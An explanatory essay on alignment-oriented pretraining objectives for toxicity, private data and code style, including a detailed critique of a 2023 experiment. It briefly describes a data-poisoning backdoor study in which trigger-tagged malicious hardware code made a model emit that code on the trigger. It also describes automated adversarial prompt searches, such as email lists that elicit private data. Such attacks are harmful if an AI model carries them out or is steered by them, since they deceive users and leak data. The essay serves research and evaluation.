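# Comparing pretraining objectives for alignment on toxicity, code and factuality

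## Pretraining objectives, scorers and trade-offs

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase of training on an enormous corpus, much of it scraped from the web. The pretraining objective is the quantity that this training maximises or minimises. In standard pretraining, that quantity is accuracy at predicting the next piece of text, whatever its content, and web text includes insults, insecure programs and false claims. Researchers have therefore proposed other objectives, and other ways of treating the corpus, that aim to keep a model from learning to produce such text in the first place. Comparing these methods requires a fair test of both how well each one works and how much general language ability the model loses.

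### Tokens, cross-entropy and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next, so it is higher when that token was less likely. If the next word in the corpus is "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53.

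Training averages these losses over many positions and adjusts the model's parameters to bring the average down. The average is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over T positions

Minimising this loss maximises the probability the model assigns to the corpus, so the literature also calls standard pretraining "maximum likelihood". At every position the model receives the real preceding text from the corpus, never its own earlier predictions, so standard pretraining does not depend on what the model would write on its own.

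Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale: the number e raised to the cross-entropy. It gives the effective number of options among which the model is choosing. A toy example from the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue":

- Model A gives each colour 1/3. The text has probability (1/3)⁵ = 0.0041, so cross-entropy is 1.10 and perplexity is 3.
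- Model B gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The text has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.041, so cross-entropy is 0.64 and perplexity is 1.89.

Model B is the better predictor of this text. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the best possible perplexity is 1, and that a model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. The n-gram chapter reports a perplexity of 962 on *Wall Street Journal* text for a model that ignores context, and 109 for one that uses the two preceding words.

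Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer. A common alternative is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. By the formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026), a loss of 3.0 on text averaging four bytes per token comes to 3.0 ÷ ln 2 ÷ 4, or 1.08 bits per byte. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), this measure still depends partly on the tokenizer, which affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits per token. Comparisons of pretraining objectives can avoid the problem by training every model with the same tokenizer.

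### Why good prediction brings bad text with it

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Over many draws from the same context, each token therefore appears in proportion to its probability.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the corpus's continuations of some context are insults, and that we count each continuation only as an insult or not. A model that gives insults a probability of 0.02 has an average loss of 0.098 on that choice. A model that gives them 0.0001 has an average loss of 0.184, because each insult in the corpus adds a large loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies, and a model at that minimum produces insults 2 per cent of the time in that context. Korbak (2024) makes the general point in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the next-token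 objective is misaligned with people's preferences unless every text in the corpus is an example of the behaviour they want.

A model that predicts well continues bad code with more bad code, because that is what usually follows in the corpus, even when the user would prefer clean code. Even entirely non-toxic prompts can lead models to produce hate speech, according to work by Gehman and colleagues that Jurafsky and Martin cite.

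For insecure code, the evidence goes beyond the mathematics, though its strength varies. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found vulnerabilities in the output of every model it tested and suggested insecure training data as the cause, but observing outputs cannot establish that. Experiments that alter the training data are more convincing. The review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) describes one in which researchers added malicious hardware-design code, tagged with a trigger, to the training examples. The model later wrote the malicious code when the trigger appeared. Xia (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, removed flawed code instead, training one model on a code dataset and another on the same dataset without its detectable vulnerabilities. The second model's programs had fewer security problems and worked about as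 well. Because the experiment compared only one pair of models, it doesn't show how much two runs would differ by chance.

Models learn falsehoods the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a large corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The loss does not distinguish a true sentence from a popular false one.

### Four things a "method" can change

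Papers tend to give a new pretraining method a single name and compare it with a baseline, but the two models may differ in their loss function, training data, way of generating text, or later training.

Some methods change the loss function, which alters how each token in the same corpus counts. For instance, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in undesirable text while raising that of the rest. Other methods keep the loss function and change the data. Filtering drops undesirable documents or tokens, while the approach in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to an ordinary training mix. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for code, divides safety work in pretraining the same way.

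Most systems adjust the model's raw probabilities before sampling, without changing the model itself. They commonly do this with a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier and rare tokens rarer. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02.

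Post-training covers everything that happens to a model after pretraining, usually instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses) and then training on human preferences between responses. A base model has been through pretraining only, so it continues text and has had no special training in following instructions. Two equal base models can differ widely after post-training. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a yardstick for comparing developers' models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, one objection in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) was that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the gap for reasoning models with publicly available weights. With base-model perplexity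 held fixed, scores on a general capability index still rose over time, at about 52 per cent of the pace of the best such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75).

A comparison that changes several of these at once cannot show which one caused the result. For example, a new loss function might appear to cut toxic outputs from 8 per cent to 2 per cent in a test that ran the new model at temperature 0.5 and the baseline at 1. The temperature alone could account for the whole drop, as it did for the word "that". If the baseline also scores 2 per cent when run at 0.5, the new loss made no difference at that temperature. A full comparison tests all four combinations of loss and temperature, since a loss function might help at one temperature and not at the other.

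Some methods change more than one thing by design. Conditional training marks text with "good" or "bad" control tokens during training and then generates after the "good" token, so it changes both the training data and the generation step. Less obviously, filtering shrinks the corpus, so a model with the same training budget must train on the remaining text more than once. A developer can still fairly test whether either method works as a whole, but that test doesn't show which change produced the result, so a paper shouldn't credit it to just one.

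### Scorers and the alignment tax

Reading enough model output by hand to compare half a dozen methods is impractical, so researchers rely on scorers. A scorer is a program that gives a piece of text a number for how undesirable it is. It may be a classifier trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic, or a code checker that counts breaches of a style guide. A language model prompted or trained to do the scoring is called a judge. A model's misalignment score is the average score of many texts sampled from it, and lower is better. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared standard pretraining with five alternatives, using 4,096 samples for each average.

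Many of the alternative methods also need a scorer during training to decide which text to drop, mark or down-weight, and any error in the scorer passes into the model. For example, Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of African American English. A filter built on such a classifier removes that text from the corpus.

Improving a model's behaviour may reduce its general ability, a loss called the alignment tax (sometimes "safety tax"). *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. That definition suits post-training, but a model trained with an unusual objective from the first step has no earlier version to compare with. Its tax has to be measured against a model that went through standard pretraining with the same architecture, tokenizer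 and budget. One convenient measure is the difference in the two models' general loss, which is the average next-token prediction error on held-out text unrelated to the behaviour in question.

Whether there is a tax at all is an empirical question. Xia saw little or no loss of working code, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition, saying that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, which seems too strong as a rule for pretraining. Evaluations can also miss a tax if they don't test the affected ability. Jurafsky and Martin cite work showing that models trained on toxicity-filtered data are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, which an arithmetic test, for example, would not reveal.

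### The Pareto frontier

With two numbers for each method, there is often no outright winner. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. Here are four methods with invented results, where lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Misalignment score | General loss | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (standard pretraining) | 0.020 | 3.00 | Yes |
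| X | 0.008 | 3.10 | No |
| Y | 0.005 | 3.05 | Yes |
| Z | 0.003 | 3.20 | Yes |

Y beats X on both measures, so on these numbers there is no reason to choose X. Among W, Y and Z, any objective that does better on one measure does worse on the other. Relative to standard pretraining, Y increases loss by 0.05, which raises perplexity from 20.1 to 21.1. Z raises it to 24.5. Whether Z's cleaner output justifies the higher perplexity depends on the use.

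Being on the frontier is weak evidence that a method is good. W has by far the worst behaviour, but it is on the frontier because no other method has a lower general loss. Which methods are on the frontier also depends on which ones the researchers included, and a gap as small as the one between X and Y might vanish if they retrained both models with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

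Most methods also have a strength setting, such as how much text a filter removes, so each method produces a curve of results. Comparing methods at one point each may only show that one team picked a gentler setting than another. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of post-training, avoids this by plotting six checkpoints (saved stages of training) for each of two methods and drawing a separate frontier through each set.

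### Held-out evaluation

A test is informative only if developers have not already fitted the model or their own choices to it. For alignment in pretraining, this condition has three parts, and an experiment can meet one while failing another.

The test text must be held out of training. If the corpus contains test sentences, the model gives them artificially high probability, which makes its loss misleadingly low. Public benchmarks are at particular risk because they are on the web, where the training data comes from. According to the n-gram chapter, researchers who keep checking the same test set while making changes also gradually tune to it, even if the model never trains on it. The usual remedy is to use a separate development set for intermediate checks and keep the test set for the end.

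The prompts must be held out as well. A team that picks its filter threshold based on how the model responds to 100 provocative prompts has tuned the threshold to those prompts, and needs new ones to test how well the model does on others.

Scorers are the easiest part of an experiment to neglect. If the same toxicity classifier provides the training signal and grades the result, a model can improve its grade by avoiding whatever the classifier flags, including harmless words, while still producing the kinds of abuse the classifier misses. Korbak and colleagues graded new samples from their models with the same scorers that had supplied the training signal.

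### Toxicity, code and factuality

Researchers measure toxicity by how often, or how strongly, a scorer rates a model's text as rude, hateful or threatening. The text and its context contain all the evidence, but people disagree about what counts as toxic, so the main concern is the scorer's errors.

Code evaluations measure how many generated programs contain security weaknesses or break style rules, and separately whether the programs work. Software can check much of this without human judgment. *Bridging Generation and Training* points out that vulnerable code can compile and run correctly, so neither measurement can replace the other.

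Factuality scorers measure how many of a model's statements or answers agree with what is known about the world. A false birthday looks just like a true one, so the scorer needs information from outside the text. Cleaning the corpus also reduces false statements less than it reduces insults. Kalai and colleagues prove that standard pretraining leads to false statements even when every training document is true, because arbitrary facts follow no pattern that would let a model work out the ones it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

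## What each objective does to the training signal

Every method in this section starts from the log-probability that a model assigns to training text. The methods differ in which text they include, how heavily they weight it, and whether they raise or lower its probability. The formulas below give quantities to maximise, so the cross-entropy loss of standard pretraining appears with its sign reversed.

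This section applies each objective to the same three-sentence document. A toxicity classifier gives the sentences scores of 0.0002, 0.02 and 0.9, and we call them the clean, mild and abusive sentences. The scores are probabilities, so the classifier gives even the mild sentence a 98 per cent chance of being harmless. Any settings come from the toxicity runs of Korbak and colleagues, whose formulas use a reward R equal to minus the toxicity score.

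### Dropping, tagging and masking text

Standard pretraining, or maximum likelihood, counts every token equally:

objective = Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens), over all tokens

All three sentences count in full.

Document filtering keeps this formula but applies it only to documents whose average score is low enough:

objective = Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) if the document's average toxicity is below t, otherwise 0

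The example document averages 0.307, well above the cut-off of 0.00078, so filtering removes all of it, including the clean sentence. If every other sentence scored 0.0002, a document containing the mild sentence would need about 35 sentences to pass the filter, and one containing the abusive sentence would need about 1,550. In the notes published with their code, Korbak and colleagues label the filtered models "Filtering median", which suggests that the cut-off removed around half the documents.

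Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a tag in front of each sentence:

objective = Σ [ln p(tag | earlier text) + ln p(sentence | tag, earlier text)], over all sentences

With a cut-off of 0.00056, the clean sentence gets the "good" tag and the other two get "bad". The model still learns to predict abuse, but only after the "bad" tag. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. They also left a random 1 per cent of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability and made behaviour only negligibly worse.

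Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, worked at a finer grain. They wanted to keep medical knowledge out of a model, but their two methods apply equally well to insults. Token loss masking skips the flagged tokens when adding up the objective, while leaving them visible as context:

objective = Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens), over unflagged tokens only

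Token removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so that the model never sees it:

objective = Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens, with flagged ones hidden), over unflagged tokens only

If the token classifier flags only one insult in the abusive sentence, the rest of the sentence still contributes fully to the training loss under both masking and removal. Masking keeps the context coherent, but the model still reads the flagged words and may form useful internal representations of them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

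### Penalising and weighting text

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for flagged sentences to the usual sum over acceptable ones:

objective = Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens), over acceptable sentences, + α × Σ ln(1 − p(token | earlier tokens)), over flagged sentences

The toxicity run used a cut-off of 0.00078 and α = 1, so training raises the probability of the clean sentence and lowers that of the other two. The mild sentence gets the same penalty as the abusive one, although its score is 45 times lower. The penalty applies to every token, including commas.

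Gradient ascent on unwanted text reverses the sign of the standard objective:

objective = −Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens), over unwanted documents

Gradient ascent alone would wreck a model, so researchers combine it with ordinary training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) first ranked documents by medical content and filtered out the highest-ranked ones, up to 20 per cent of the corpus's tokens. It then trained normally on the rest, but took one ascent step on documents from the top 5 per cent after every 50 steps. Ascent steps act on whole documents, so if the example document were in such a set, they would lower the probability of its clean sentence along with the others.

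Once a token has become improbable, unlikelihood more or less stops penalizing it, while gradient ascent still penalizes it at nearly full strength. The strength of each penalty is the size of the objective's slope with respect to the token's logit, the raw score the model uses to compute probabilities. For a token with probability p, the slope is −p for unlikelihood and −(1 − p) for gradient ascent. Both equal −0.5 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the slope is −0.01 for unlikelihood and −0.99 for gradient ascent.

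Reward-weighted regression has no penalty. It multiplies each sentence's log-probability by a weight that shrinks as the sentence gets worse:

objective = Σ exp(R/β) × ln p(token | earlier tokens)

The setting β controls how sharply the weights fall. With β = 1, the clean sentence gets a weight of 1.00, the mild one 0.98 and the abusive one 0.41. Training still teaches the model to produce the abusive sentence, but at about two-fifths of the usual strength.

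Advantage-weighted regression compares each reward with an expectation. As the model reads, an extra output V estimates the reward of the current sentence, and the weight depends on how far the actual reward exceeds or falls short of it:

objective = α × Σ exp((R − V)/β) × ln p(token | earlier tokens) − (1 − α) × Σ (V − R)²

The second sum trains V to be accurate. The toxicity run used α = 0.5 and β = 1. Suppose V is −0.05 at the start of the abusive sentence, when nothing yet points to abuse. The weight there is exp(−0.85), or 0.43. By the end of the sentence, the insults have made the outcome obvious and V has dropped to −0.85, so the weight rises to 0.95. The method therefore mainly reduces the weight of text at the point where it unexpectedly gets worse.

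### The distribution each objective aims at

Given unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a model that can represent any distribution, most of these objectives lead to a definite set of probabilities. For example, only three words might follow the context "You are a" in the corpus: "friend" 60 per cent of the time, "fool" 30 per cent and "idiot" 10 per cent. The sentence is clean 90 per cent of the time after "friend", half the time after "fool" and never after "idiot". Clean sentences have a toxicity score of 0, and flagged ones have a score of 0.9.

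| Objective | friend | fool | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Conditional training, after "good" | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Loss masking of flagged sentences | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Token loss masking, only "idiot" flagged | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Reward-weighted regression, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Reward-weighted regression, β = 10 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

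Maximum likelihood reproduces the corpus frequencies, written q(word) here. Korbak describes conditional pretraining as imitating internet text conditioned on alignment scores, and Bayes' rule gives the result:

p(word | context, "good") = q(word) × P(clean | context, word) / P(clean | context)

For "friend" that is 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.69, or 0.78. The denominator is the overall share of clean sentences after this context.

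Sentence-level loss masking has the same target as conditional training when both use the same unit of text and the same threshold. Masking counts only the tokens in clean sentences, so it fits the word frequencies of clean sentences, which the formula above describes. The tags on earlier sentences add no information, because the scorer computed them from text already in the context. Any difference between the two methods in an experiment must then come from finite data, granularity or optimisation. Two plausible causes are that conditional training gets practice in grammar and facts from the flagged sentences, which masking leaves out of the loss, and that a small model has to use some of its capacity to learn what the tags mean.

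The equivalence also assumes that a "good" tag precedes every generated sentence. In their toxicity and private-data runs, Korbak and colleagues supplied the tag only at the start and blocked the model from generating either tag after that. The only untagged sentences in training were the random 1 per cent, which follow ordinary corpus frequencies. In the limit, then, only the first generated sentence would come from the clean distribution, and later ones would be whatever usually follows a clean opening. If a real model stays cleaner than that, it has generalised the tag's effect beyond the tagged sentence, which the objective doesn't require. The code-style runs were closer to the theory because the model could generate a "good" tag before each new line.

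Token loss masking gives a different result because it evaluates each word separately. "Fool" keeps a probability of 0.33, although half of the sentences that continue from it end badly. Sentence-level masking accounts for those endings and lowers the probability to 0.22.

Document filtering trains the model to match the frequencies in the documents that remain. If a context occurs only in removed documents, the model has no target for it. Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering medical text gives no explicit signal about how the model should behave on that subject, so its behaviour there emerges from training on everything else. A toxicity filter has the same problem with abusive prompts. Token removal has a similar gap because flagged words never appear in the contexts it trains on. Conditional training and sentence-level masking do have a target after an abusive prompt, because the corpus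 contains clean sentences that follow abusive ones.

Unlikelihood training can make harmless, predictable words less likely. If only two words are possible at a position, penalising one is the same as rewarding the other, because 1 − p for one word is p for the other. With α = 1, the best probability for a word is the fraction of all cases where it appears in an acceptable sentence plus the fraction where the other word appears in a flagged one. Suppose that "States" follows "the United" 99 per cent of the time in both kinds of sentence, and that 20 per cent of these sentences are flagged for reasons that appear only later. The best probability for "States" is then 0.792 + 0.002, or 0.794, which raises the loss on the word from 0.01 to 0.23. The code-style run used α = 0.01, which would leave the probability at 0.988 but also makes the penalty on flagged text slight. Korbak and colleagues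 measured very low accuracy for the toxicity model when it had to predict the last word of a passage, as one would expect from this effect.

Reward-weighted regression uses a target distribution that multiplies each sentence's corpus probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, so with β = 1 no weight can be lower than exp(−1), or 0.37. After any given context, a toxic sentence therefore keeps at least 37 per cent of its corpus probability, and longer training cannot achieve a tenfold reduction in abusive sentences after that context.

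Subtracting an expectation V doesn't change this if V depends only on the text before a token. V then scales the weights of all candidate tokens equally and cancels out, so advantage-weighted regression has the same target as reward-weighted regression, though it may make training steadier. The result is worse if V also depends on the token itself, because subtracting a good estimate of V removes most of the difference between promising and unpromising tokens and moves the target back towards maximum likelihood.

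Gradient ascent has no such target, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Where the model ends up depends on the size and frequency of the ascent steps and on how much ordinary training happens between them, so "gradient ascent" may refer to quite different interventions in different papers.

### When reward weighting is almost switched off

In the 2023 runs on private data, the reward was minus the number of private items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, per character of text. The reward-weighted run used β = 10, so a sentence with one item per 100 characters has a reward of −0.01 and a weight of exp(−0.001), or 0.999, which is practically the same as standard pretraining. To give this sentence the same weight as the abusive one in the toxicity example, β would have to be about 0.011, roughly 900 times smaller. The code-style run also used β = 10, and even a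 line with one style violation for every two characters would have a weight of 0.95.

These numbers would be wrong if the code scaled up the rewards before exponentiating them, but the released files show no sign of that. The *gifted_hugle* page on Hugging Face has the full configuration of the private-data run. It lists the method's name, α = 1 and β = 10 for the objective, and no options for the scorer. A configuration for a code-style run, also on Hugging Face, has the same objective settings. Korbak and colleagues' notes for the code don't mention rescaling either. This evidence against rescaling is good but incomplete, because a multiplier written directly into the loss function might not appear in any of these places.

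The units are also unclear, because the dataset's description on Hugging Face defines each sentence's score as the percentage of words detected as private data, while the paper and the code notes both count items per character. The percentage definition would have a large effect, since one private word in a 17-word sentence would score about 6, for a weight of 0.55. But the filtering cut-off for private data was 0.000286, which makes that definition unlikely. As a percentage, the cut-off would be one private word in 350,000. Per character, it is one item in 3,500 characters, or roughly one every page or two, which is a far more natural cut-off for ordinary documents.

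Korbak and colleagues found that reward weighting improved behaviour only slightly. For private data and code style, this is weak evidence about the method, because at β = 10 it was barely applied. They chose 10 because it gave the best results on behaviour and general ability among the values they tried, but if they tried nothing near 0.01, they missed the range in which the weights have much effect. The toxicity result is more informative because weights of 0.41 are a real intervention, though the 37 per cent floor still applies.

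The paper reports that reward weighting also significantly reduced general ability, which is puzzling because weights of 0.999 should not have that effect. On toxicity, part of the reason may be the batch size, the number of text sequences used in each model update. The reward-weighted run used batches of 1,024 and the baseline used 64, so on the same token budget the reward-weighted run made about 3,150 updates instead of 50,354. On private data, however, the batch sizes and learning rates were equal. Another possible cause is that the code runs the method as advantage-weighted regression with α = 1. In the formula, that setting stops V from being trained but leaves it in the exponent. Unless the code also removes V from the exponent, the weights include the output of an untrained estimator.

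### Consequences for measurement

Most of these objectives are designed to raise the loss on unwanted text. In the "You are a" example, the loss on "idiot" is 2.30 for maximum likelihood and 3.00 for reward-weighted regression with β = 1. For conditional training after "good", and for both kinds of loss masking, it has no finite limit. If a researcher adds abusive text to a general test set and finds a higher loss, that increase is an intended effect of the objective and should not count as an alignment tax.

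The same number also does not prove that a method works. Rathi and Radford note that loss masking has an advantage on this measure because it directly changes the loss on flagged tokens. They therefore also gave their largest models multiple-choice and open-ended questions to check whether the knowledge itself was weaker. With conditional training, the loss on abusive text depends on which tag the evaluator puts in front of it. The same model should have a high loss after "good" and a low loss after "bad".

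Even the ranking of objectives on ordinary text depends on how clean that text is. On a test of only clean sentences beginning "You are a", the expected loss on the next word is 0.66 for maximum likelihood, 0.58 for reward weighting with β = 1 and 0.52 for conditional training after "good". Maximum likelihood ranks last here because it assigns probability to words that never occur in the test, but it ranks first on unsorted text because its probabilities match the corpus frequencies. General loss must therefore be measured on text unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

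Training losses are not comparable across objectives. Reward weighting scales the loss down by its average weight, unlikelihood adds a penalty term, and filtering averages the loss over documents that may be easier or harder to predict than the baseline's. The finished models should instead be compared by their plain next-token loss on the same held-out text. For models trained with tags, that text should include the tags. When Korbak and colleagues compared their conditional models with GPT-3, they put the "good" tag before each sample of GPT-3's text.

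Samples generated without a prompt mostly test a method in contexts where it had training data. In theory, the objectives differ after an abusive prompt, where filtering and token removal provide no training target. A comparison therefore needs abusive prompts as well.

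## The 2023 experiment on toxicity, private data and code style

The settings in the formulas above come from an experiment by Korbak and colleagues. They pretrained small models from scratch with the standard objective and five alternatives: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. They compared these on three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, private data and badly formatted code. Conditional training did best overall. Its advantage on toxicity is large, at least as measured by one classifier, but the results on private data and code are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests.

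### Models, tasks and scorers

Every model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about 27 per parameter. According to the scaling laws used in the experiment, this is the best balance of model size and data for that amount of computing power.

| Task | Training text | Scorer | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
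| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents | Detoxify | Probability that the text is toxic |
| Private data | 1.95 million documents | Scrubadub | Private items per character |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files | pycodestyle | Style violations per character |

The documents came from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the Python files came from GitHub. Detoxify is a classifier trained on online comments. Pycodestyle checks code against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which covers things like spacing, so insecure code can pass. During training, the scorers rated each sentence or line of code separately.

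The private-data score comes from Scrubadub, which looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and uses a language-processing model to find the names of people, places and organisations. If it recognises both names in "Marie Curie moved to Paris", they add as much to the score as two social security numbers. A model can therefore lower its score by leaking fewer phone numbers, or just by writing less about particular people and places. The score doesn't depend on whether a phone number is real or appeared in the training text. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* instead sorts personal information by type and level of risk, and identifies shortcomings in existing detectors.

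The experiment measured behaviour on 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. The models received no prompt, except for the "good" tag given to those trained with conditional training. Sampling used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. The settings were the same for every model, but they suppress rare continuations, so the scores probably understate how often each model would produce unwanted text if sampled from its unmodified probabilities.

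To measure general ability, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model. They sampled 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 and compared the probabilities that the two models gave each text:

KL = (1/N) × Σ [ln p(text under GPT-3) − ln p(text under the new model)], over N texts

A lower KL divergence from GPT-3 is better. The experiment used the same GPT-3-written texts for every model, so the GPT-3 term is constant. The difference in KL between two models is therefore the difference in their average loss on those texts. For code, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, replaced GPT-3.

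### Unprompted text and the Pareto frontier

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Measures of the worst samples, such as the expected highest score among 25 samples, also fell about tenfold.

The drop in actual toxicity may be larger than thirteenfold. Only about 5 per cent of sentences, the safest ones, reportedly received the "good" tag, for which the toxicity cut-off was 0.00056. Even harmless sentences must therefore usually score somewhat higher than that. If this background score from harmless text accounts for about 0.0006 of each average, the remainder fell from 0.0135 to 0.0005, a factor of 27.

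The "bad" tag therefore also covered about 95 per cent of sentences, most of them harmless. When a reader asked what the models wrote after that tag, the authors replied that the text tended to be toxic, though not always. In theory, it should be toxic only about 5 per cent more often than the corpus as a whole, because the tag excludes only the safest twentieth. The authors had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tags. The 5 per cent figure probably applies only to toxicity, since the cut-off on the other two tasks was zero and "good" meant that the scorer had found nothing.

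Among the five alternatives, conditional training had both the lowest misalignment score and the lowest KL on toxicity. It also had the lowest misalignment score on private data, though not the lowest KL. On code style, filtering had a lower misalignment score than conditional training but the largest KL penalty of any method, so both are on the Pareto frontier. The caption of the paper's main figure calls conditional training strictly optimal on code style, which contradicts the lower misalignment score that the text reports for filtering. Conditional training was the only alternative on the frontier for all three tasks.

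Filtering had the best or second-best misalignment score on every task, but it also had the largest KL penalty on private data. One likely reason for the penalty is how much text it discarded. The paper reports keeping the best-scoring 25 per cent of documents, not the half that the "median" label suggests, and training on them about four times. It doesn't state whether the same share applied to all three tasks.

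Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially, but it reduced private data and style violations only slightly. The two reward-weighted methods improved behaviour only a little on any task.

With conditional training and filtering, misalignment scores were still falling when training ended, so the researchers infer that more data would reduce them further. A reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. The researchers said they were not sure, but that the improvement with more data was weak evidence that the results would hold.

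### Automated adversarial prompts

Unprompted samples show what a model writes by default. To find out what someone could provoke it to write, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, search for harmful prompts. They started from a pool of existing prompts and repeated three steps:

1. Draw 512 responses from the model under test to each new prompt, and average their misalignment scores.
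2. Pick four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high averages.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask it for more, and add 20 of its attempts to the pool.

The experiment ran ten searches per model and task, each lasting ten rounds. Averaged over the pool, conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and private data, the conditional models had lower scores after ten rounds than the standard models had after one. But scores under all the alternative objectives kept rising and had not clearly levelled off by the tenth round.

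The most effective prompts that the paper lists give a less favourable picture:

| Task | Top prompt against standard pretraining | Top prompt against conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Private data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the worst listed prompt was more effective against the conditional model. For private data, that prompt was a list of five made-up email addresses. The score of 0.058 means one item every 17 characters, so the model probably continued the list. These are individual prompts, and finding a single stronger one could change the ranking, but they show that a much better average does not guarantee a better worst case.

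The position of the tag may have contributed to this weakness. In these searches, the "good" tag came before the adversarial prompt, but in training on private data it came only before sentences without any detected items. The model should therefore almost never have seen a "good" tag followed by five email addresses. In a separate toxicity test with fixed prompts, the configuration in *hungry_saha*, the released conditional model, puts the tag after the prompt, directly before the response. Comparing the two positions would show how much of the weakness comes from where the tag is placed.

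The code-style scores are also flawed because, for that task alone, they cover the prompt as well as the response. The top prompt against the conditional model consists of ten assignments without spaces, joined by semicolons, so it would score badly whatever the model added. Some of the 0.71 therefore comes from badly styled code that InstructGPT wrote in the prompts.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity, and a test on a fixed set of difficult prompts confirmed this. The highest-scoring prompt against it, the single letter "B", averaged only 0.008. On private data, however, unlikelihood training was the least robust method. Its success on toxicity may partly reflect damage to the model, which was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage from the rest of it. An abusive prompt can't have much influence on a model that makes little use of its context.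 The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The search was also slightly unfair to the standard baseline model, because the authors chose settings to get the highest possible scores from it and then used the same settings against all the other models. They still ran a separate search against each model, so this probably explains only a small part of the large differences on toxicity.

### General ability after training

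Conditional training had its best result on general ability on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. For both text tasks, toxicity and private data, the conditional models were slightly more accurate on this test than models trained with standard pretraining. The other alternatives were mostly less accurate, especially for the toxicity models, although unlikelihood training matched standard pretraining for private data.

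The alternatives fell further behind standard pretraining on code than on the text tasks. On HumanEval, a model writes short programs, which are then run against tests. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 10 attempts passed or, in a second measure, at least one of 100. Only filtering caught up with standard pretraining, with 100 attempts. Filtering and both reward-weighted methods matched or beat conditional training, while unlikelihood training came last.

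The two measures of ability give different results for filtering, which had the largest KL penalty on code but did best of the alternatives on HumanEval. A model can predict Codex's typical output poorly and still write programs that work, so the frontier for code depends on which ability matters. If the paper had plotted HumanEval scores instead of KL, filtering would have beaten conditional training on both axes, at least with 100 attempts.

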